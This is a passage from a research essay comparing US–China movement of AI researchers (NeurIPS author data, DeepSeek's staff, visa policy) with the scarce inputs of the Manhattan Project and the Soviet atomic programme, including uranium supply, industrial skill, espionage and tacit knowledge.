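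The Economist calculates that by 2028 top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one if the trend continues. Another three years like the last three would bring China's share to about 46 per cent and the United States' share to about 22 per cent. But the shares moved almost twice as fast between 2019 and 2022 as they did in the last three years, so the shift may already be slowing.

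Returnees make up only a small share of the authors with a Chinese first degree who now work in China. In the 2025 sample, about 60 of every 100 authors with a Chinese first degree stayed in China for graduate study, so at most 40 went abroad for a graduate degree. The Economist found that 28 per cent of those with foreign graduate degrees had returned, up from 12 per cent in 2019. Of every 100, then, 68 now work in China and at most about 11 of those are returnees, or roughly one in six.

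### Did the Chinese researchers in America stay?

Matt Sheehan, who worked on the original tracker and is now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Sophie Zhuang revisited the 2019 sample. Of its 675 authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in junior research posts. With a sample of 100 people, the true share who moved to China could plausibly be from 5 to 18 per cent.

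The Economist's return rate is higher because it covers different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group that was already in the United States in 2019, whereas The Economist counted researchers who published papers in 2025, many of whom must have finished their degrees more recently. The Economist's method also exaggerates returns, because a graduate who becomes a professor in Beijing keeps publishing at NeurIPS, while one who joins OpenAI often stops publishing and drops out of the sample.

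Sheehan and Zhuang describe why some people leave America. Chinese students have faced long visa delays since 2018, and American prosecutors brought espionage-related cases against Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Early-career researchers who had returned to China told The Economist about good jobs, interesting work and being near their families. Some still thought America was a better place to do research, or complained about long hours at Chinese companies.

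The United States also seems to be attracting fewer newcomers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the company Zeki on people who write AI papers, file patents or release models. On a 12-month average, arrivals in the United States exceeded departures by 324.6 at the peak in 2022 but by only 26.0 in 2025. The summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), reports an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country. That wording is too strong, because the figure is arrivals minus departures and would also fall if more people left. Zeki's data also exclude talent in China, so they can't show how many people the United States gains from China or loses to it.

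### What conference figures miss

More NeurIPS authors now work in China than in the United States, yet the best American models are still ahead. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable models from American organizations in 2025 and 35 from China. Having more conference authors evidently isn't enough to lead at the frontier.

One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their best work, so some of their most experienced people never appear in the sample. Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to keep methods private. The Economist acknowledges both problems. NeurIPS authors also include many students. Among active AI researchers in China, 47 per cent are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West, according to the data company Digital Science.

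The few hundred people who train a frontier model are also too few to change the percentages much. Papers in the 2025 sample averaged between six and seven authors, so the whole conference had more than 30,000 author credits. If 300 experienced model-builders moved from California to Beijing and each had one paper at the conference, the American share would fall by about one percentage point. A sample of 600 papers could easily miss that change, though it might matter more to the frontier than everything else in the table.

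Chinese-born researchers seem to make up a large part of at least one leading American AI team, but no outsider has comparable figures for all such teams. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's new AI division in 2025 described half of them as being from China. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the 483 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution. Among all NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent had a Chinese first degree. The GPT-5 list includes people in marketing and design, which probably lowers its figure.

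### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek names hundreds of people on its papers, so researchers can study one company near the frontier directly. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the people named on the company's first five papers, published between January 2024 and early 2025. It uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers that lists where each author worked at the time. The Hoover Institution, Zegart's employer, published an update in June 2026 that added two more papers.

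| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known employers or universities | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Over half the authors whose careers are known had no record of working or studying outside China. Most of the American stays were short. Of the 49 people in the first study with American links, 31 had them for only one year and nine for five years or more. Only three of those nine were still at American institutions.

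The records of individual careers are less reliable than the totals suggest. OpenAlex builds its author profiles largely with software, which can mix up people who share a name. The American employers it lists for DeepSeek authors include the drug company Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas. It links Dejian Yang, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, to the British arm of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. They could still have spent time abroad as visitors, but some of the foreign careers in the Hoover data probably belong to other people.

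The data on the 31 people who worked on every paper is another warning sign. In 2025 Zegart and Johnston had career data for 28 of them, and half of those had only ever been at Chinese institutions. In the 2026 update, only ten of the 31 had. These should be the same 31 people, because adding papers can only remove people from the group. Changes in the database are a more likely explanation for the drop than people taking posts abroad in the meantime, though a few may have done so.

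Mistaking one researcher for another usually adds foreign posts that the person never held. The share of DeepSeek authors who trained entirely in China is therefore probably higher than in the Hoover figures, and the number who learned their skills in America is probably lower. But not all of these people build models. Of the 197 people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

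Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to dispute the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with untested young researchers. The median author in their study had 249 citations, not far below the median of 338 for contributors to OpenAI's report on its o1 model, and the 31 people on every paper had a median of 501. DeepSeek's main researchers therefore already had respectable academic records. But citation counts don't measure experience running large training jobs, and some of the best people for that work may have few publications.

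### Who returned, and for what job

Most of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang found took influential jobs. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. His company, Moonshot, which he started in 2023, makes the Kimi models and has raised more than a billion dollars.

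Large companies have also recruited people with recent experience at American laboratories. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead basic research in Seed, the division that builds its AI models. In December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist, in charge of its work on large language models. If Nathan Lambert is right that a small core group makes the decisions that matter, one returnee who directs research could have more effect than dozens in other jobs.

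It is unclear how much difference these researchers have made. ByteDance and Tencent already had large research teams and were spending heavily on chips, so a better model can't be credited to one appointment. Moonshot is stronger evidence that a researcher's move can matter, because the company wouldn't exist in its present form without Yang. But he left university several years before the current methods for training reasoning models appeared, so most of what Moonshot knows about them must come from elsewhere. His American training probably gave him research judgement and contacts rather than a rival's recent secrets.

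### Visas and travel limits

The main legal dispute in the United States is over the H-1B, a visa that employers apply for on behalf of skilled workers. On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a one-time $100,000 fee on new applications for people outside the country. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000. People who already held H-1B visas were exempt, according to Mondaq's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation*, as were people already in the country on student visas, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Halts Trump Visa Restrictions as Appeals Court Rejects Bid to Reinstate*.

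American courts have disagreed about whether the fee is lawful. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, as the Los Angeles Times' *H-1B visa fee upheld by federal judge* (2025) reports. On 8 June 2026 a court in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that the president had no power to impose, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to reinstate it during the government's appeal. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026) notes that the conflict could reach the Supreme Court. Trump extended the order in September 2026 while the litigation continued, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026).

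Even if the fee returned, it would be a small cost for a frontier company, since Anthropic spends about that much per employee each month. Universities and young start-ups, where many researchers begin their careers, would find it much harder to pay. IBTimes UK reports that very few employers have paid it so far. Uncertainty about future rules may do more harm than the fee, because a student choosing where to do a five-year doctorate has to guess what the rules will be at the end.

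China has tried to attract people with money and easier entry. The government's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing. The K visa, in force since 1 October 2025, lets young foreign graduates in science and technology apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. The visa makes no difference to most returnees, because they are Chinese citizens and don't need one.

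Chinese limits on departures are known only from press reports. Around the start of March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Later that month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The reports describe official advice and a company's practice, not a published law. If they are accurate, Chinese officials and managers also believe that valuable know-how can leave with a person.

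### Would restricting people slow a rival more than restricting chips?

Zegart and Johnston argue that export controls and spending on compute can't by themselves protect the American lead, because researchers also carry knowledge with them when they move. The careers of returnees such as Yang give some support to the stronger claim that the United States could slow China more by limiting who studies and works in the United States than by limiting China's access to chips.

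But such limits would also take researchers away from American companies. If the United States had kept out all 100 of the people whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, it would have stopped ten from taking their experience to China but lost the 87 who stayed. Even at The Economist's more recent return rate of 28 per cent, it would lose more than two researchers for each one it kept from returning. The ten who went back included some very influential people, but an immigration officer could hardly have identified them in advance.

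China might also have ended up with those ten people anyway. Some would have studied at Tsinghua or in Britain and still joined a Chinese company. They would have missed some personal contact with American researchers, but they could have read the same papers and used the same open models. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, accepts that limiting access may weaken China but sees openness to foreign researchers as the main American advantage. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019.

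Nobody has measured how much limits on researchers' movement between countries would delay a Chinese model. For limits on chips, there is at least the anonymous forecast about Moonshot's overseas compute, which is weak evidence but suggests a large and fairly quick effect. Keeping out students would take years to have any effect, since most are years away from leading a project.

Chip controls and visa limits may also work against each other. Researchers tend to go where they can get chips and good pay, and the leading American companies offer more of both. Chip controls make Chinese laboratories less attractive, which helps American companies keep Chinese researchers, while visa limits push the same people towards China. A rise in the number of researchers returning to China after both policies changed could reflect pay in China, American hostility or the growth of China's own industry,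 and the career data can't separate these causes.

### Can a country train its own experts?

DeepSeek is good evidence that China can train people to build models close to the frontier. Over half of the researchers credited on its papers trained and worked only in China, and the core contributors to R1 all earned their degrees there. DeepSeek built its models while short of chips, so its researchers had fewer chances than their American counterparts to learn by running very large computing jobs.

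Researchers who trained entirely in China may still have learned from returnees. Five of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample became professors, and each could teach dozens of students who never leave China. Those students would appear in the Hoover data as trained entirely at home. A returnee's effect can therefore grow for years after the move, while the country needs fewer new returnees.

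DeepSeek's researchers also built on American methods, so their record can't show how quickly China would advance if American companies stopped publishing and rivals could no longer study those companies' products.

Few other countries could copy China's approach. China produces about half of all NeurIPS authors, so it can lose many graduates and still have enough to staff several companies. India also trains many researchers, but nearly all of those in MacroPolo's 2019 sample had gone abroad, and only a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked at home. A smaller country might train excellent people and then lose them to whoever offers more chips and better pay.

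## What was scarce in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bomb programme?

In the 1940s the United States tried to slow the Soviet atomic bomb programme by guarding what its own scientists had learned about the bomb and buying up nearly all the uranium then known to exist. Soviet spies obtained much of this knowledge during the war, but Soviet officials had great difficulty finding uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

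A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. To make it, the United States and the Soviet Union had to build factories unlike any that existed before. They also needed scientists who could design a bomb. Each country could make the material and design the bomb at the same time, so the date of its first bomb depended on which task finished later.

### Where the American money went

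The US Army ran the Manhattan Project with help from Britain and Canada. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, or some $30 billion in 2012 prices. The figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
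| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Everything else | About $64 million | 3% |

Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, took 4 per cent of the money, while Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium for it, took 84 per cent. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs. The rest is chemically the same, so a plant has to separate the two by a very small difference in weight. Each pass through the equipment changes the mixture only slightly, so operators must repeat the step many times. Hanford's reactors turned some of their uranium into plutonium, which workers had to extract by remote control from dangerously radioactive fuel.

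Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work, so General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, paid for several at once. Two of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about $500 million each, and a third cost $16 million. Together, the three plants took 53 per cent of the project's budget. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* puts enrichment's share at 63 per cent, but that figure covers everything at Oak Ridge, including the headquarters and a research laboratory. It also puts enrichment at three-quarters of the workforce. Part of the spending on enrichment was for speed, since with more time Groves could have waited to see which method worked best and built only that.

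Even if uranium accounted for all the spending on "special operating materials", it made up only 5 per cent of the Manhattan Project's total cost. The project could buy rich ore from the Belgian Congo, and some of that ore was already in the United States when the army took over.

Contractors employed about 125,000 people on the project at the peak in mid-1944, but they had to hire far more than that to keep the work going. By the end of 1946 they had taken on about 610,000 people, and more than 560,000 had left. That is nearly five hires for every job at the peak, although many people left because construction or the war had ended. With so much turnover, most of the jobs must have been ones that a newcomer could learn quickly. The scientific side was much smaller. By 1945 Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents and Los Alamos had 6,000, according to the National Park Service's *What is the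 Manhattan Project?*

For the uranium bomb, at least, the designers had to wait for fissile material. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, the United States had made enough enriched uranium for one bomb and could not have made enough for another before January 1946, so it dropped the first on Hiroshima without ever testing the design. This is better evidence that fissile material set the date than its large share of the budget, which, like Anthropic's spending on chips, isn't proof.

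### What the companies could do that physicists couldn't

Physicists at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Producing plutonium in quantity meant turning that experiment into an industrial plant. Groves gave the job to DuPont, a chemical company, which agreed to do it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont knew little about nuclear physics, but it knew how to design a large plant, get thousands of parts to arrive in the right order and train people to run the plant safely. At the peak it had about 45,000 construction workers at Hanford.

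DuPont's caution also rescued the first Hanford reactor. The Chicago physicists had designed it with about 1,500 fuel channels. DuPont's engineers, partly on the advice of the physicist John Wheeler, added about a third more in case the calculations were wrong, which some of the Chicago group thought a waste of time. When the reactor started in September 1944, its power faded within hours because the reaction produced a substance that absorbed neutrons. The operators overcame the effect by putting fuel in the spare channels. Without those channels, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor, which could have taken many months.

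At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide ran one of the two big enrichment plants and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran the other. Tennessee Eastman trained young women, many of them straight from high school, to watch dials and adjust the controls. Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who oversaw the site, later described a contest in which these operators produced more than scientists from the laboratory that had invented the equipment. The scientists apparently kept stopping to investigate small changes in the readings, while the operators just corrected them.

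These companies had built up their organizational know-how over decades, and Groves could obtain it by contract. He also had experience of his own from managing the construction of the Pentagon. The American bomb therefore required industrial skill but was not delayed by a lack of it. The Soviet Union could not count on the same advantage because much of its industry was in ruins.

### The setback at Los Alamos

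Dennis reports that theorists at first expected the bomb to be easy to design. Some told younger colleagues that the problem would be solved as soon as there was enough fissile material.

In spring 1944 Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium, from a small reactor at Oak Ridge. The laboratory's physicists had previously studied only tiny samples made in another way, and the new material behaved differently. By July they had concluded that the simple bomb design they were planning would not work with it. The alternative was much harder and depended on research that had barely begun. In August the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized the laboratory around this second design. His staff were still unsure that it would work when they made the parts for the test of 16 July 1945.

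If Los Alamos had failed to design a working implosion bomb, Hanford's plutonium would have had no immediate use. The United States would have had one uranium bomb in August 1945 and no other bomb until 1946. Scientific know-how therefore limited the pace too. Los Alamos took 4 per cent of the project's money, and the 21 per cent spent on Hanford was useful in 1945 only because Los Alamos succeeded.

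But the physicists could hardly have discovered the problem much earlier, because they needed plutonium from a reactor to see it. Progress on the design had to wait for industry to produce material that would have been useless without the design. An earlier reactor would probably have sped up the bomb more than extra physicists in 1943.

### A small project until Hiroshima

Soviet scientists were working on the physics of a bomb before they had any stolen documents, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 2018). In a 1941 paper that they didn't publish, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of fissile material, not tons. They started from an article by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, who used it to reach a similar conclusion. The German invasion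 in June 1941 stopped their work.

That September, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb, according to a history from OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Energy Department. Moscow soon received a secret report in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Holloway, quoted in the New York Review of Books, judged that the report almost certainly came from John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge University.

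The report's information was good, but nobody in Moscow acted on it for about a year. German troops were advancing on the city, the government had no people to spare, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

Stalin approved a research project on 28 September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge in early 1943. Kurchatov doubted that it could help win the war, and he found it hard to recruit people while every other project needed them. Holloway estimates that the whole effort employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

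The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to make a Soviet bomb the country's highest priority, in a decree he signed on 20 August 1945. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, even though the war had killed about 27 million Soviet people and devastated the western part of the country. Moscow already had a description of the American plutonium bomb by then, so the missing input had been the decision to devote people, factories and money to building one.

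### The search for uranium

*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. Its first experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor for making plutonium would need 150. Stalin could order people to build a factory, but his officials did not know where to find the uranium for it.

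Uranium had few uses before the war, so hardly anybody had looked for it. Groves took advantage of this. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves's purchasing organization controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium and that this seriously hampered the Soviet project. At the end of the war, American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to the Soviets. American bombers had already attacked a factory near Berlin that made uranium metal.

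In 1943 the Soviet Union asked American companies for a few hundred kilograms of uranium compounds. Groves let the sale go ahead because a refusal would have hinted at his own project, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

In May 1945 about 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany to look for equipment, specialists and uranium. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, so Oleynikov thinks its research must have almost stopped for two months. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, searched for the uranium. A bookkeeper at a Berlin factory directed them to a building where somebody had experimented with it. Company records there showed that a firm had shipped several hundred tons, and under interrogation one of its managers revealed that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 Neustadts, ten of them in the Soviet zone.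 The two physicists searched nine of those ten without success, then found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather tannery in the tenth.

Other teams found nearly 100 tons at the bombed factory and smaller amounts elsewhere. In a 1946 report, Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Some of that weight was oxygen and other elements, but the uranium was enough to fill both the experimental reactor and the plutonium reactor.

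Kurchatov believed that German uranium had saved a year. Holloway and Oleynikov both repeat this estimate, but their only source is Khariton's memory of what Kurchatov had told him. It is still plausible, because the seven tons of uranium available before the search were less than a sixth of what the first reactor needed.

In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a range of hills in the Soviet zone of Germany. Mining them took an enormous number of people. Official Soviet figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, show more than 600,000 people at work on the nuclear programme:

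- about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany;
- more than 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union;
- more than 200,000 in construction;
- about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory, the plants and similar places.

Roughly half of the workers in the Soviet programme were looking for uranium or mining it. The Manhattan Project employed no comparable workforce, because it bought most of its ore from a mine in the Congo that others had developed. The comparison is loose, since the Soviet figures date from two years after the first test and the American ones leave out the Congolese miners. Still, uranium ore was a minor expense for the Americans, while obtaining it employed more people than any other part of the Soviet programme.

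### What the German specialists added

Soviet search teams also brought back people. Holloway puts the number of Germans at about 200, while Oleynikov counts almost 300 at a single institute in the late 1940s, including prisoners of war. Some went willingly, such as the Nobel prizewinner Gustav Hertz, who felt he could not compete with physicists in America. Others had little choice. Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of Germany's main uranium producer, spent ten years in the Soviet Union after two Soviet scientists in the uniforms of secret police colonels asked him to join them for a few days of discussions.

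Riehl made the clearest contribution to the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had never produced pure uranium metal on an industrial scale. Riehl and a small group of Germans set up a plant in a disused munitions factory near Moscow, using equipment from his old company. They began with the methods they had used in Germany, but soon adopted a faster way of purifying uranium that Riehl had read about in a Russian translation of the history of the bomb that the US government published in August 1945. Two of his colleagues had the new process ready to run by June 1946. The published account helped them a great deal, but they had also spent years working with uranium.

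The group also depended on German supplies. The process required a metal that no Soviet plant made, so aircraft brought it from a factory in Germany until the autumn of 1946. In 1949 Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the only German to receive the honour.

Most of the other German scientists worked on enriching uranium. They improved the equipment and won several Stalin Prizes, but the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so their work did little to speed up the 1949 test, which used plutonium. Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons institute, concludes that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without German help, but would have taken longer. He thinks Germany's uranium may have mattered more than its scientists.

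### From the first reactor to the test

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946, four years after the one in Chicago. Beria came to watch and asked how he could be sure it was working. By then Khariton was scientific director of a new weapons laboratory at Sarov, where he found little except an old monastery and a small armaments factory. According to The Independent, the town then disappeared from Soviet maps.

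Prisoners did much of the work of building the plutonium plant near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, as they did on many large Soviet projects of the time. The bomb programme was closely tied to the prison camps from the beginning. The secret police department that supervised Kurchatov's laboratory had grown out of the administration of mining and metalworking camps, and it took over uranium mining in December 1944. The first director of its uranium research institute had run a nickel works where many prisoners died.

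Workers loaded the plutonium reactor with uranium in 1948, but it soon broke down. Holloway says it was out of action for a year. The main shutdown was probably shorter, because a full year would be hard to fit between a start in 1948 and a test in August 1949.

The enrichment plant had worse trouble. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American plants at Oak Ridge, including blueprints, and Soviet engineers chose the same method because they knew it had worked. But when the plant opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines, it produced nothing useful. Bearings failed and the equipment corroded. Khariton and Kurchatov would have used enriched uranium for the first bomb if it had been ready. The engineers knew from the blueprints what to build, but they had to find out for themselves why their own version did not work.

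Kurchatov originally promised to deliver bombs in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the programme would miss that date, and later postponed it again. The August 1949 test astonished most Americans, but it was about two years behind the original Soviet schedule. The delays Holloway describes came from making plutonium and enriched uranium, not from designing the bomb.

### What the spies passed on

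Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain before the war, went to Los Alamos in 1944 as one of the British scientists. He told the Soviet Union how the plutonium bomb worked and gave it important facts about plutonium itself. Soviet physicists had no plutonium samples to test, but they learned from Fuchs about the problem that had forced Oppenheimer to reorganize his laboratory, so they did not have to discover it when their own reactor started up in 1948.

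At least three other people at Los Alamos spied for Moscow. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes two of them, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he began. Historians identified a third, Oscar Seborer, in 2019 and are still waiting for American files that may show exactly what he worked on.

Kurchatov had to use the intelligence material without revealing where it came from. He showed some of it to Khariton. He gave others advice that seemed to come from remarkable intuition, or results that they took to be the work of another Soviet group. Many of the scientists were upset to learn, around the end of the Soviet period, how much of the guidance had come from spies.

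Neither Beria nor the scientists fully trusted the stolen documents, which might have contained mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. Wellerstein says that Soviet scientists repeated all the American work independently. Khariton told Holloway that they chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Copying a design known to work was also safer for the scientists, who expected severe punishment if the test failed. Even after the explosion, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test whether this one had looked the same.

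In 1948 the Soviet leadership set up two groups to work on the hydrogen bomb and gave only one of them a design that Fuchs had passed on. The other group, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, devised the weapon that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Holloway has found no sign that intelligence helped Sakharov. The American design in Fuchs's documents was unsuccessful, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of the 1945 material. But it suggests that by 1948 Soviet physicists could design advanced weapons without being told how.

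### How much time did the spies save?

In the 2018 interview, Holloway said that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the stolen information, but he thought they would have worked more slowly. He did not say how much more slowly. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists put the time saved at about two years, but it attributed the number only to "some estimates". Ord (2022) describes Soviet spying as a dramatic success, which is certainly true of the amount of information obtained but does not establish how much sooner the bomb was ready.

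Wellerstein thinks the time espionage saved is very hard to measure because Soviet scientists redid the work. He also points out that most of the effort in building a nuclear weapon goes into making the fissile material. The spies sent some information about that, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of it themselves. Gordin gives no figure for the time saved either. In his account, the shortage of uranium, the poor state of heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet Union most.

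Once they were free to do so, Russian participants argued in public about how much the Soviet bomb owed to spies. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993) used information from Vladimir Barkovski, a colonel in the intelligence service, about the service's part in the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible in *The Khariton version*. Khariton had seen some of the stolen material, so he was better placed to judge than most of his colleagues, but he also had more of a reputation to protect. Mark Kramer, who studies the Cold War at Harvard, believes that the spies helped Soviet scientists more than they would admit, because they could avoid false leads (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

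People disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme, partly out of pride and partly because they mean different things by "saved". The British report of 1941 helped persuade Kurchatov that a bomb was practical. He learned from later documents which methods of making fissile material the Americans had chosen, and Fuchs supplied a working design. Someone who counts all of this will reach a higher estimate than someone who counts only the design.

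A stolen design also saves time only if the design would otherwise have been the last part of the bomb to be ready. If the plutonium would have been ready in the summer of 1949 regardless of the design work at Sarov, then Fuchs saved the Soviet Union two years if Khariton's team would have needed until 1951 to produce its own design, and no time if it could have done so by 1948. Nobody can know which is closer, because the team never had to work without the stolen design.

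The same reasoning applies to the German uranium. Kurchatov credited it with saving a year, and some people credit the spies with saving two, but these savings can't simply be added together. If the plutonium would have been delayed until 1950 without the uranium, and the design until 1951 without Fuchs's information, then losing both would have delayed the bomb until 1951, not 1952.

### Did uranium set the pace?

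There is a strong case that uranium was the scarce input in the early years of the Soviet programme. By the middle of 1945 Moscow had a description of the American bomb but only a small fraction of the uranium it needed for an experimental reactor. A few hundred tons of uranium helped where more documents would not have, and Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that this uranium had substantially changed the situation.

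Uranium may no longer have been the main constraint in 1948. The 300 tons from Germany were enough to start the plutonium reactor, and the new mines were producing more. The delay then came from turning uranium into plutonium in a new plant with a faulty reactor. Once the search teams and miners had supplied the ore, the constraint became industrial skill, which the United States had been able to hire from DuPont.

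American forecasts also show how people with different experience judged what would be scarce. Gordin has compared several of them:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected time or date |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | Eight years with a major effort |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
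| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953 |

Groves knew about the uranium shortage, which was itself a secret, and he understood how much industry the bomb required. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles but did not allow for Stalin's power to take factories from Eastern Europe, send huge numbers of people into the mines and ignore what civilians needed. Groves also seems to have left espionage out of his forecasts. The physicists' forecasts were closer, partly because they thought mainly about the science, the one part Stalin could not speed up through terror.

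Compulsion had limits in industry too. Stalin could put hundreds of thousands of people to work on uranium, but he could not prevent the reactor from breaking down or make the enrichment plant produce anything in 1948. The Soviet Union took about four years from Stalin's decree to its first test, while the United States had taken about three and a half without knowing in advance that a bomb would work. Stolen information gave the Soviet Union a better start, but it was a poorer country and still had to build almost the whole industry.

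## How much bomb-making knowledge travelled only with people, and is AI alike?

Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but took four years to test a copy. Producing the plutonium took much of that time. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb-makers also had to relearn skills that no document could convey. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented nuclear weapons.

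### The argument for uninvention

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a book that reprints the article, argues that the ability to build nuclear weapons could be lost, although most people assume the weapons are permanent because nobody can make the world forget the physics. The explicit knowledge is now in too many libraries to disappear, but tacit knowledge survives only while people practise and teach it. After a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, everyone who had it would be dead. A government that wanted the bomb back could read whatever the old designers had written, but it would have to work out the rest for itself, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier the second time.

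The argument depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. The history of Los Alamos suggests that a lot of it is, because the laboratory's founders badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. But some of this growth came from work that the planners had meant to do elsewhere. The newcomers may also have brought explicit knowledge from other trades, a possibility that MacKenzie and Spinardi admit historians had not properly checked.

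The sociologists also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, without asking for secrets. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict what a weapon would do, but they said the programs captured 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of it. Designers needed judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't.

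A new recruit with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and another said about 70.

The interviewees had a reason to stress their own judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and one of their main arguments was that designers learn from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed this, but found that the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement was essential. Computer specialists agreed, though they might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious weakness is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error, and a cruder bomb might need much less judgement.

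### What later programmes had to relearn

Countries that built the bomb after 1945 knew it was possible and could read the official American history, but none of the programmes with well-documented dates finished faster than the Manhattan Project. If explicit knowledge had been enough, one might expect them to have been faster.

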